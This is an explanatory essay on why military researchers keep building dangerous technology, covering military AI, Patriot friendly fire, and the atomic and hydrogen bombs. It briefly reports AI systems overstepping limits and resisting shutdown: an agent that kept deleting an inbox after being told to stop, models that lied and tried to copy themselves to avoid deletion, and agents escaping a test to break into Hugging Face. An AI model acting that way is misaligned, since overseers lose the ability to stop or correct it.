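# Why military researchers keep building technology they believe is dangerous

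## What military researchers do and which dangers they can foresee

Military research is scientific and engineering work that contributes to military systems, such as missiles, radars, cipher machines and software that helps officers pick targets. Governments have funded it on a large scale since the Second World War, and a growing share of it concerns artificial intelligence. Many military researchers know that their work could kill the wrong people, widen a war or escape human control, and most of them carry on. Their jobs differ greatly and the dangers of their work are largely unrelated to each other, so both need describing before their reasons can be explained.

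### Who does the work

The most obvious group of military researchers works in state laboratories. John Hawley, who investigated the missile accidents described below, was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. Defence firms such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin employ the engineers who turn military requirements into weapons. Universities take military grants, and a few run whole laboratories for defence work, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. The newest group works at commercial AI companies that sell general-purpose models to armed forces. Someone there who trains a language model to write better code contributes to a military system once an army uses the model, even if they have never read a military requirement.

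Military researchers overlap with practitioners, meaning the officials, officers and advisers who commission, use or regulate the technology. For example, when the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot air-defence system, its task force included two people from Lincoln Laboratory, others from the contractors General Dynamics and SAIC, and a retired Marine general as co-chair. But practitioners need not build anything, and their opinions are an unreliable guide to what engineers think.

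### What military AI is

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a case in which the software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead, and the software suggests a bomb with a larger blast. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the extra civilian risk against letting the target escape. They still make the decision, but the software has already determined which options they see. The US defence department's directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, does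 not cover such systems.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones, such as missiles that home in on enemy radars, have existed for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes newer types, including Ukrainian drone modules that finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. Another is the German firm Helsing's Centaur software, which flew a Gripen fighter, with a human supervisor on board, in a test against a piloted one. The paper argues that the problems differ by system. People using a decision-support system may stop thinking and accept what the screen shows, while the worry with many autonomous weapons is reliability. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the AI researcher Stuart Russell compares these weapons to chess programs, whose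 moves the programmer does not choose. A weapon's designer can likewise foresee kinds of mistake but not each attack.

In May 2026 the Pentagon, recently renamed the War Department, published *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which listed eight companies that would put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic was not on the list. It had wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes. About 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September, according to an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). OpenAI says its own contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous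 weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late October the Pentagon ordered a study of how commercial AI should reach classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

### Four dangers

**Harm when the system works.** Russell's example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate. According to a UN report, forces in Libya used Kargus in 2020 against fighters who were already retreating. Russell considers this a breach of the laws of war, and he also objects that someone had supplied the drones despite an arms embargo. He expects much smaller weapons to follow, cheap enough to send out by the million, and greater accuracy would make those more dangerous.

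**Harm when the system fails.** The Patriot missile system tracks objects by radar and fires interceptors at hostile ones. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was deployed to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen wrongly showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

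The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs how a missile battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The computer sorted objects partly by flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. A friendly aircraft can identify itself by answering an automatic radio query, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the US. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to engage early and trust the system, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably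 have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. About ten days later, another battery's system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

People had seen much of this coming. The Defense Science Board called the poor performance of the identification equipment "not exactly a surprise", since it had shown up in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) notes that operational testers had also found that the Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. Hawley's own account, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), traces the crews' errors to choices that software engineers, testers and commanders made years earlier. Designers had automated every function they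 could and left the operator to watch for mistakes, a job people do badly. The F/A-18 case was harder to foresee. Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce a false missile track, and Ding grants that developers would have struggled to discover this beforehand.

Friendly fire is still a problem. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, without killing anyone. A Patriot and a Kuwaiti fighter were both suspected, and the cause was still unknown when New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared.

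**Escalation** is the growth of a crisis or conflict to a higher level of violence, up to nuclear use. It can happen even when every machine works as designed. In a wargame at RAND, an American research institute, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a war can start without any AI deciding to start it. Automated systems, hurried people and incomplete information can together cause one.

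In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at once, choosing among options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear launch, and either could announce one thing and do another. The program occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more violent one and told only the side whose move it had changed. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Newer models have since replaced these three, and a game is poor evidence of how often a real crisis would go nuclear. The effect of deadlines deserves more attention, because GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit. A developer who tested it only without a deadline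 would have badly misjudged how it would behave under one.

**Loss of control** means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), gives a small everyday example: an AI agent began deleting the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta and carried on when she told it to stop. Scharre also counts the Patriot shootdowns as a warning about lost control. I think most engineers would agree that the shootdowns should be kept separate from the inbox case, because the US military effectively took the Patriot offline after the second shootdown, and it stayed off.

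More capable systems raise the question of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and operators intend. Training rewards what trainers can measure, which may differ from what they want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a targeting system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. An operator who notices the problem can retrain the system or switch it off. Control is at risk when the operator cannot notice the problem or cannot act on it. Scharre points out that models in tests have lied, manipulated files and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm into the chance that someone deploys a misaligned system and the damage that follows if they do. War could raise both, though according to the paper there is less evidence for this than for escalation.

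### The case for the work, and Forge's case against it

People defend weapons research on the grounds that others have weapons. A state that can hit back may deter an attack, and one that can shoot down missiles may survive it. The Patriot's record also supports this argument. In the same campaign, its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or killed anyone. A designer could weigh that record against the deaths of three airmen and honestly defend the system, while still wanting the fault fixed.

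American and British diplomats similarly argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by identifying targets better. Russell replies that this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons as they now use drones. Civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves, he says, if more groups use the weapons, more often and in less clear-cut situations. Yet Russell, who campaigns for a ban, thinks scientists owe some help to people who are willing to die to protect them.

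The philosopher John Forge argues that even if a war is just, the research behind its weapons may not be. Research produces a design, which is knowledge of how to do harm, and the design outlasts the war that prompted it. Other people can copy or improve it, and the researcher cannot know whom they will use it against. Defence or deterrence may justify holding weapons against a present threat, but Forge thinks neither can justify harms that continue into an unknown future. Weapons research therefore needs its own justification, and he thinks it has none.

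Forge seems right that researchers cannot foresee the future harms of their designs. It is less clear that his conclusion follows, because they cannot foresee the attacks those designs will prevent either. A defender of Forge could answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever supplies the means to harm. His argument also covers only work that aims at a new or improved weapon, or at the platforms and equipment needed to use one. That includes the work of the engineer at Raytheon, but not obviously that of someone who trains a general language model, at least until a colleague adapts the model for targeting.

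### One engineer, four states of mind

Suppose an engineer called Ruth writes the software that an air-defence system uses to tell aircraft from missiles. A test shows that the software sometimes confuses the two. Ruth delivers the next version on schedule, doesn't protest, and stays with the firm for ten more years.

The researcher may not have known about the danger. Secret work is compartmentalised, so each person learns only the part they need, and the test report may have gone to another office. She may have read it and thought the risk worth taking, for example if she expected one friendly aircraft to be lost in a long war and several hundred soldiers to be saved from missiles. She may have thought the risk too high but carried on for the salary, for her team, or because she expected her successor to be worse. Or she may have guessed from the title what the report said and chosen not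 to open it. This differs from ignorance, because she avoided the report on the basis of what she suspected it said.

Ruth acts the same way in every version. Even in the one where she thinks the risk is too high, she isn't necessarily acting against her own judgement, because whether the project should exist is a separate question from whether she should leave it.

An anonymous survey could help show what military researchers believe, if it asked both how likely the harm is and whether the work should go on. Researchers have asked American and Chinese defence experts about the risks of military AI. But a survey is poor at detecting avoidance, since someone who has deliberately avoided learning about the risks can truthfully answer "don't know". A resignation is strong evidence that one person found the work unacceptable, but only weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed thought. Letters,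 diaries and memos from the time are better evidence because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out, and historians of the atomic bomb have many of them.

Interviews can reveal what the files leave out, though hindsight may colour what people remember. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the defence firm RCA, worked on Aegis, a combat system for warships. Jaffe wanted its display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and recalls "literally screaming at my boss" about it, Ding reports. The display went into service without this feature. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, reported that a climbing Iranian airliner was descending towards them, and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Jaffe's account deserves some caution because he gave it after events had proved him right. Without it, though, an outsider would have little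 reason to suspect that anyone at RCA had worried about the display, because the official investigators wrote 153 pages on the disaster without mentioning the firm.

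## How the atomic bomb project continued after its original reason was gone

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented case of scientists continuing work that troubled them. Many joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Germany was not close to building one when it surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Americans had a bomb to test. Almost all the scientists kept working after the surrender.

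### The fear of a German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make very powerful bombs possible. According to an official history by the Department of Energy, Einstein also believed that the German government was supporting the research. *Scientists and War* (Crowley, 2004) reports a talk in which the historian Daniel Kevles also points out that Germany had surprised the Allies with poison gas in the First World War, and they did not want to be surprised again.

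Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had the idea of an atomic bomb in February 1939 but tried to forget it because he thought scientists should not make such things. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls arguing with himself all summer, then deciding to work on the bomb when Hitler invaded Poland. Rotblat reasoned that if Hitler had the bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so the Allies needed one so that nobody would use it. He began experiments in Liverpool late that year and came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, at the beginning of 1944.

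He soon doubted that he was needed. The Americans had enormous resources, nobody was bombing their factories, and they were still far from finished, so the Germans could hardly be ahead. But he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut, so he stayed, unhappily, for most of the year.

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was living. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the bomb project", Rotblat recalls Groves remarking that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He is the only source for the story and admits that he didn't remember the exact phrase. It is plausible, though, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the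 enemy since about two weeks after taking charge.

Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. According to The New York Review of Books, Groves presumably told James Chadwick, the head of the British team at Los Alamos, who told Rotblat. Rotblat asked to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief then showed Chadwick a thick file of accusations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The dates in it were easy to refute, and the chief conceded the file was worthless, but he forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat was to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

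That order matters when judging the people who stayed. Rotblat may have been the only scientist who left on these grounds, and his colleagues could not learn from his example because they did not know why he had left. Most of them probably hadn't heard what Alsos found either.

### Rotblat's list of reasons

Rotblat's essay gives several reasons why colleagues who had joined because of Germany did not leave when he did. The most common was scientific curiosity. They had spent years on theoretical predictions and badly wanted to see whether these would come true, so they put off debating the bomb's use until after the test.

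Others accepted that the bomb could save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to work against any further use only once there was peace. Rotblat adds in his interview that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners led many people who had wanted the bomb as a deterrent to think that it might have to be used.

A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that speaking up alone would damage their careers.

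Rotblat thought all these people, whom he calls scientists with a social conscience, were a minority. He writes that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Times Higher Education's *Pure science, no apologies* describes the Los Alamos physicist Robert Serber as one of those who believed that research should be done for its own sake and its consequences left to others.

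This list is the nearest thing to a survey of motives at Los Alamos, but it has weaknesses. Rotblat wrote it forty years later. He could not discuss his decision with colleagues after making it, so he relied on conversations from before the decision and from long after the war. He also gives no numbers, and colleagues who said little about their scruples may still have had them. In the list's favour, Rotblat is candid about himself. He had worked on the bomb for months after he stopped believing in the German threat, and he says he could not guarantee that he would behave differently another time.

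### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Nobody left the project over the most extreme danger raised there, because by 1945 the physicists believed that calculations had ruled it out. In the summer of 1942, a small group met in Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist who was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. At very high temperatures, light atomic nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding nitrogen until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the planet.

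J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided they had to press on in case the Germans were doing the same, and would try to calculate the risk in the meantime. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had started work on the problem at once. In an interview in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he says he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

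The fullest version of the calculation is a secret report that Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote in 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. Burning can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The three physicists therefore calculated a "safety factor", the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain:

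S = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

The air can keep burning only if S, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, falls below 1. To be cautious, the physicists overestimated the gain. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could supply. The main loss occurs when hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. These X-rays carry the energy away because air is highly transparent to them.

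At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. The margin narrows as the air gets hotter, but *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* (2026) explains that S, the ratio of losses to gains, never falls below about 1.6. The margin is that narrow only at temperatures of many billions of degrees, which a bomb would have to produce throughout a ball of air 57 metres in radius. In a smaller ball, the fast particles from each fusion would fly out before heating the nitrogen inside. The first bomb fell short of heating the 57-metre ball by a factor of about a hundred million.

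Bethe told Horgan it was absolutely clear before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, that the bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire, and that the idea never crossed his mind as he watched. He had worried only that a part he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi took bets beforehand on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe saw as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, a senior scientific administrator, was so stunned by the length of the flash that for a moment he thought it had happened.

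Bethe's certainty probably went a little beyond the evidence. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke say the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that it isn't known whether the physicists used exactly this reasoning before Trinity. He also notes that the 1946 report ends less confidently than it begins, with a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way and a recommendation for further work. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, though Wellerstein suspects he was exaggerating the old danger to make the new weapon sound safe.

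Many later accounts include a figure that the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *The American Weekly* in 1959. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive during the project, a three-in-a-million chance would mean an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* argues that Compton probably did set this limit, since he lived for three more years and never disputed the article.

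There are better reasons to doubt the three-in-a-million figure, and it shouldn't be used as evidence of how much risk the scientists accepted. Buck was paraphrasing a conversation about events 17 years earlier, and no known calculation from the project produces odds of this kind. The 1946 report gives a ratio of energy rates, 1.6, which can't be converted into a probability. Bethe said that Compton had never seen his calculations and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a letter printed in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe added that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In his memoir, published three years before Buck's article, Compton wrote that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, which is a stricter test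 than three in a million. The figure has also changed in retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million.

The episode shows that people on the project would raise a terrifying possibility and work on it honestly. But they were also the only people who judged the answer, and the work went ahead while they did. This danger suited them unusually well because they could settle the question with physics, which they could not use to predict what governments would do with the bomb.

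### The Franck Report, the petition and the poll

Most of the written dissent came from Compton's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists there, led by the German refugee James Franck, wrote a report on the bomb's political consequences. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, say that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that they now felt compelled to take a more active part. Their main argument was that other countries would soon build bombs after the war, leaving the United States especially exposed because so many of its people and factories were in a few large cities, and that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. A surprise attack on Japan, they wrote, would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed, so they recommended first showing the bomb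 to the world in an uninhabited place.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town (Nuclear Museum). The question went to a panel of four scientists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and the physicist Ernest Lawrence. Within days they replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (reprinted in Ptak 2008). They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Their doubts about a demonstration were reasonable, since a bomb might fail in front of its audience, or Japan's leaders might see it work and fight on. But in raising those doubts, the panel did not answer Franck's argument about the arms race.

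Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped persuade Einstein to write to Roosevelt, petitioned President Truman in July 1945. In *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*, he and 69 co-signers in Chicago wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, were also holding meetings on the subject, according to *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, one of the signers there. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, but Groves's office held on to it, and Truman did not see it before the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

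Compton had meanwhile asked for a poll. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, describes how it worked. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups one at a time. Each person put the number of the preferred option in an envelope. Of about 250 scientists, 150 voted:

| How to use the new weapons against Japan | Votes | Share |
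|---|---|---|
| 1. In whatever way is militarily most effective, at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Public demonstration only, with no military use | 16 | 11% |
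| 5. Keep the weapons secret and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

In Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll* (2010), the bookseller J. F. Ptak points out that people read the results of the scientists' poll to suit their needs. The first three options, which all allow for full military use, together got 87 percent. Options 2, 3 and 4, which all start with some kind of demonstration, got 83 percent. Option 2 was ambiguous because the question did not explain what a "military demonstration in Japan" was. Some voters may have pictured a bomb over an empty bay, others a bomb on a naval base. Compton told Washington that the scientists favoured this option and that he did too, and he could support it while also supporting the bombing of Hiroshima.

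The date of the vote is also uncertain. Daniels wrote "Thursday, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday, and historians usually give the 12th. If the historians are right, the scientists voted before the Trinity test, without knowing whether the bomb would work.

The poll still shows that the scientists cared how the bomb was used, since only 15 percent chose to leave that to the military. But all three protests concerned the bomb's use. None included a request to stop making the bomb, and the people who wrote and signed them did not resign in protest.

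### Did the project run on its own momentum?

Several participants later said the project had carried them along. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019) quotes Robert Wilson, a Los Alamos physicist, who said it was as though "we had been programmed" and were working as automatons. Wilson also said he could not understand why he hadn't left when Germany surrendered, and that people were not thinking that way at the time. Near the end of his life, Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Oppenheimer testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up the project than after the German surrender.

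These statements are honest, but most of them came decades after Hiroshima, from people who regretted it. Their regret may have made them remember thinking less than they did. They had a lot to consider in 1945. More than 12,000 Americans died in the battle for Okinawa that spring, and the army planned to invade Japan itself in November. American firebombs had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March. By then, Kevles says, the war had "almost completely shattered" moral feeling about the bombing of civilians, among scientists as well as officials. Someone who compared the atomic bomb with an invasion and more firebombing could sincerely decide to finish building it.

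Researchers who dreaded the bomb could also argue that completing it might help the peace. Wilson had called a meeting at Los Alamos on what the bomb would mean for civilisation. As he remembered it, Oppenheimer persuaded the audience that the worst outcome would be for the war to end with the bomb still secret, because the delegates about to found the United Nations ought to know that such a weapon was possible. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worried about an arms race for similar reasons and wanted openness between the powers.

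Comparing the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories is one way to test the momentum claim. The Chicago scientists had designed reactors for making plutonium, and by 1945 most of that work was over. With time to spare, they produced the Franck Report and the petition. Los Alamos was working towards a deadline and produced neither. This suggests that being busy did suppress doubt, but the laboratories also differed in other ways. Chicago had Szilard, a tireless organiser, and Oppenheimer discouraged Teller from passing the petition around Los Alamos. Teller himself wrote to Szilard on 2 July that the accident of having worked out the weapon gave scientists no right to a say in its use.

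There were good reasons to finish the bomb in 1945, and some people, including the four on the panel, weighed them. Many others seem to have moved from fear of a German bomb to other wartime reasons without ever deciding to. Rotblat was unusual because he had tied his participation to a condition and left when it no longer held.

### The hydrogen bomb

The debate over the hydrogen bomb after the war showed what the scientists would do without the pressure of daily casualties. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, and its power has no obvious upper limit. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer,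 for an opinion.

The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present opposed the all-out effort to build the Super. They gave it a better than even chance of success within five years, but the only design they had was awkward. It needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in the same reactors as plutonium, so producing it would leave less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The members believed those bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the Super might become a weapon of genocide, and that by declining to build it the United States could set an example of limits to war. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon an evil thing in any light and wanted to invite other countries to join a promise not to develop it.

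A group of people who had built the atomic bomb advised against building the hydrogen bomb, but they were overruled. Senior members of Congress, the military chiefs and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, pressed Truman to go ahead. On 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted only a few minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. His advisers said they could, and he announced that work would continue. A later section discusses the fear of a rival. The decision matters to the question of momentum because elected politicians made it against the advice of the leading scientists. *Misuse of Science* (Atiyah, Benjamin and colleagues, including Rotblat, 2000) points out that scientists nonetheless urged their governments on, and gives Teller's campaign as an example, though as history and not as an accusation. Teller had no power to order a hydrogen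 bomb, but Truman would have had less reason to consider one without him and his allies.

Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb but later helped develop it. Teller tried to recruit him in the autumn of 1949, and Bethe refused after some hesitation and long talks with friends. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists publicly declared that no nation had the right to use such a bomb, however just its cause. After North Korea invaded the South that June, Bethe began to help at Los Alamos, at first hoping to prove that the weapon was impossible. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a far better design, which uses the radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burns. Bethe spent much of 1952 at the laboratory, and the first full test took place that November.

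Hans Bethe explained his work at Los Alamos in a 1968 interview. The Korean War had made him think that the Cold War might turn into open war. He also believed that somebody else would do the work if he did not, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He said this had seemed quite logical, but he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. In 1995, aged 88, he called on scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons.

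Oppenheimer also changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) recounts his hearing before a security panel of the Atomic Energy Commission in the spring of 1954. The government had suspended his access to secrets, and one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Asked about this, he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said that was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He added that if the committee had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951, he could hardly imagine its report having the same tone.

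Oppenheimer made the remark while explaining why he had stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote it as a confession about Los Alamos. He was speaking to a panel that could end his career for that resistance, so it helped him to suggest that no scientist would have held out against the new design. But the explanation also has some substance. Part of the committee's case in 1949 was that the Super was clumsy and would cut into plutonium production, and a good design answered that objection. The committee's warning about genocide remained and, if anything, was more urgent for a bomb that was sure to work. Oppenheimer still thought the new design would have changed the committee's tone, which is stronger evidence for the pull of a good technical idea than the famous phrase itself.

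Oppenheimer slightly misremembered the history of the atomic bomb when he told the panel, "I do not think anybody opposed making it." Rotblat had left Oppenheimer's laboratory nearly ten years earlier because he thought there was no longer any reason to make the bomb. He was under orders to say that he was going home for his wife.

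## What American and Chinese defence experts say about the risks of military AI

The files of today's military AI projects are still closed, so outsiders rely on other evidence of what insiders believe. In the United States, officials, officers and advisers answered a long confidential survey in 2026, but few of them build the technology themselves. In China, officers and weapons engineers have published many articles on military AI and its dangers, but most sign their names and all write under censorship.

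### The Institute for Security and Technology survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires. The survey had more than 70 questions, and anyone who finished could claim $150. Of the respondents, 87 percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those had worked in the defence department. The group included retired generals, former White House staff, diplomats and intelligence officials.

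The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Estimates varied widely. About a quarter of respondents said 15 percent or less, and another quarter said 75 percent or more.

Respondents may also have had very different events in mind when they thought about loss of control. An agent that keeps deleting emails after its owner tells it to stop is outside human control for a few minutes. A system that copies itself across the internet could stay out of control for good. Many respondents apparently imagined something short of disaster. While 87 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of loss of control, only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, a much longer period. Most put the chance of human extinction below 1 percent.

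The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Respondents might give higher figures today.

The most common concern about military uses was that AI would accelerate decisions beyond what human commanders can handle, which about 62 percent of respondents listed among their top three concerns. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, and the danger that a rival's AI would erode American superiority came third. More than half also expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent expected it to lower that risk. Yet only 2 percent thought AI offered the US military no significant opportunities.

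Respondents also chose which limits they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI does not start military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
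| No autonomous killing without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Respondents almost unanimously endorsed a rule on nuclear use that the US government already follows. They gave the least support to the two limits that resemble what Anthropic wanted in its Pentagon contract. Forty-four percent did not choose to rule out machines that kill without a person's approval, even though the group ranked such weapons second among its military worries.

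Forty-two people also answered an optional set of questions about nuclear weapons. Half of them were concerned about putting AI into nuclear command systems, and 21 percent were positive. The main fear was an accident, such as a false warning that leaders had no time to check during a crisis.

### Is the risk higher than they would accept?

The institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, write in the foreword that they were looking for a "Compton Constant" for AI. The term refers to the limit that Arthur Compton supposedly put on the chance of igniting the atmosphere, a story they tell with more confidence than the evidence allows. Their version for AI, however, is based on answers that people gave directly.

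Each respondent estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by picking a range, such as 1 percent to just under 5 percent. They also picked the highest risk they thought society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. They disagreed widely about this limit. About 35 percent set it below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to set one.

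Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. The published percentages translate into these numbers of people:

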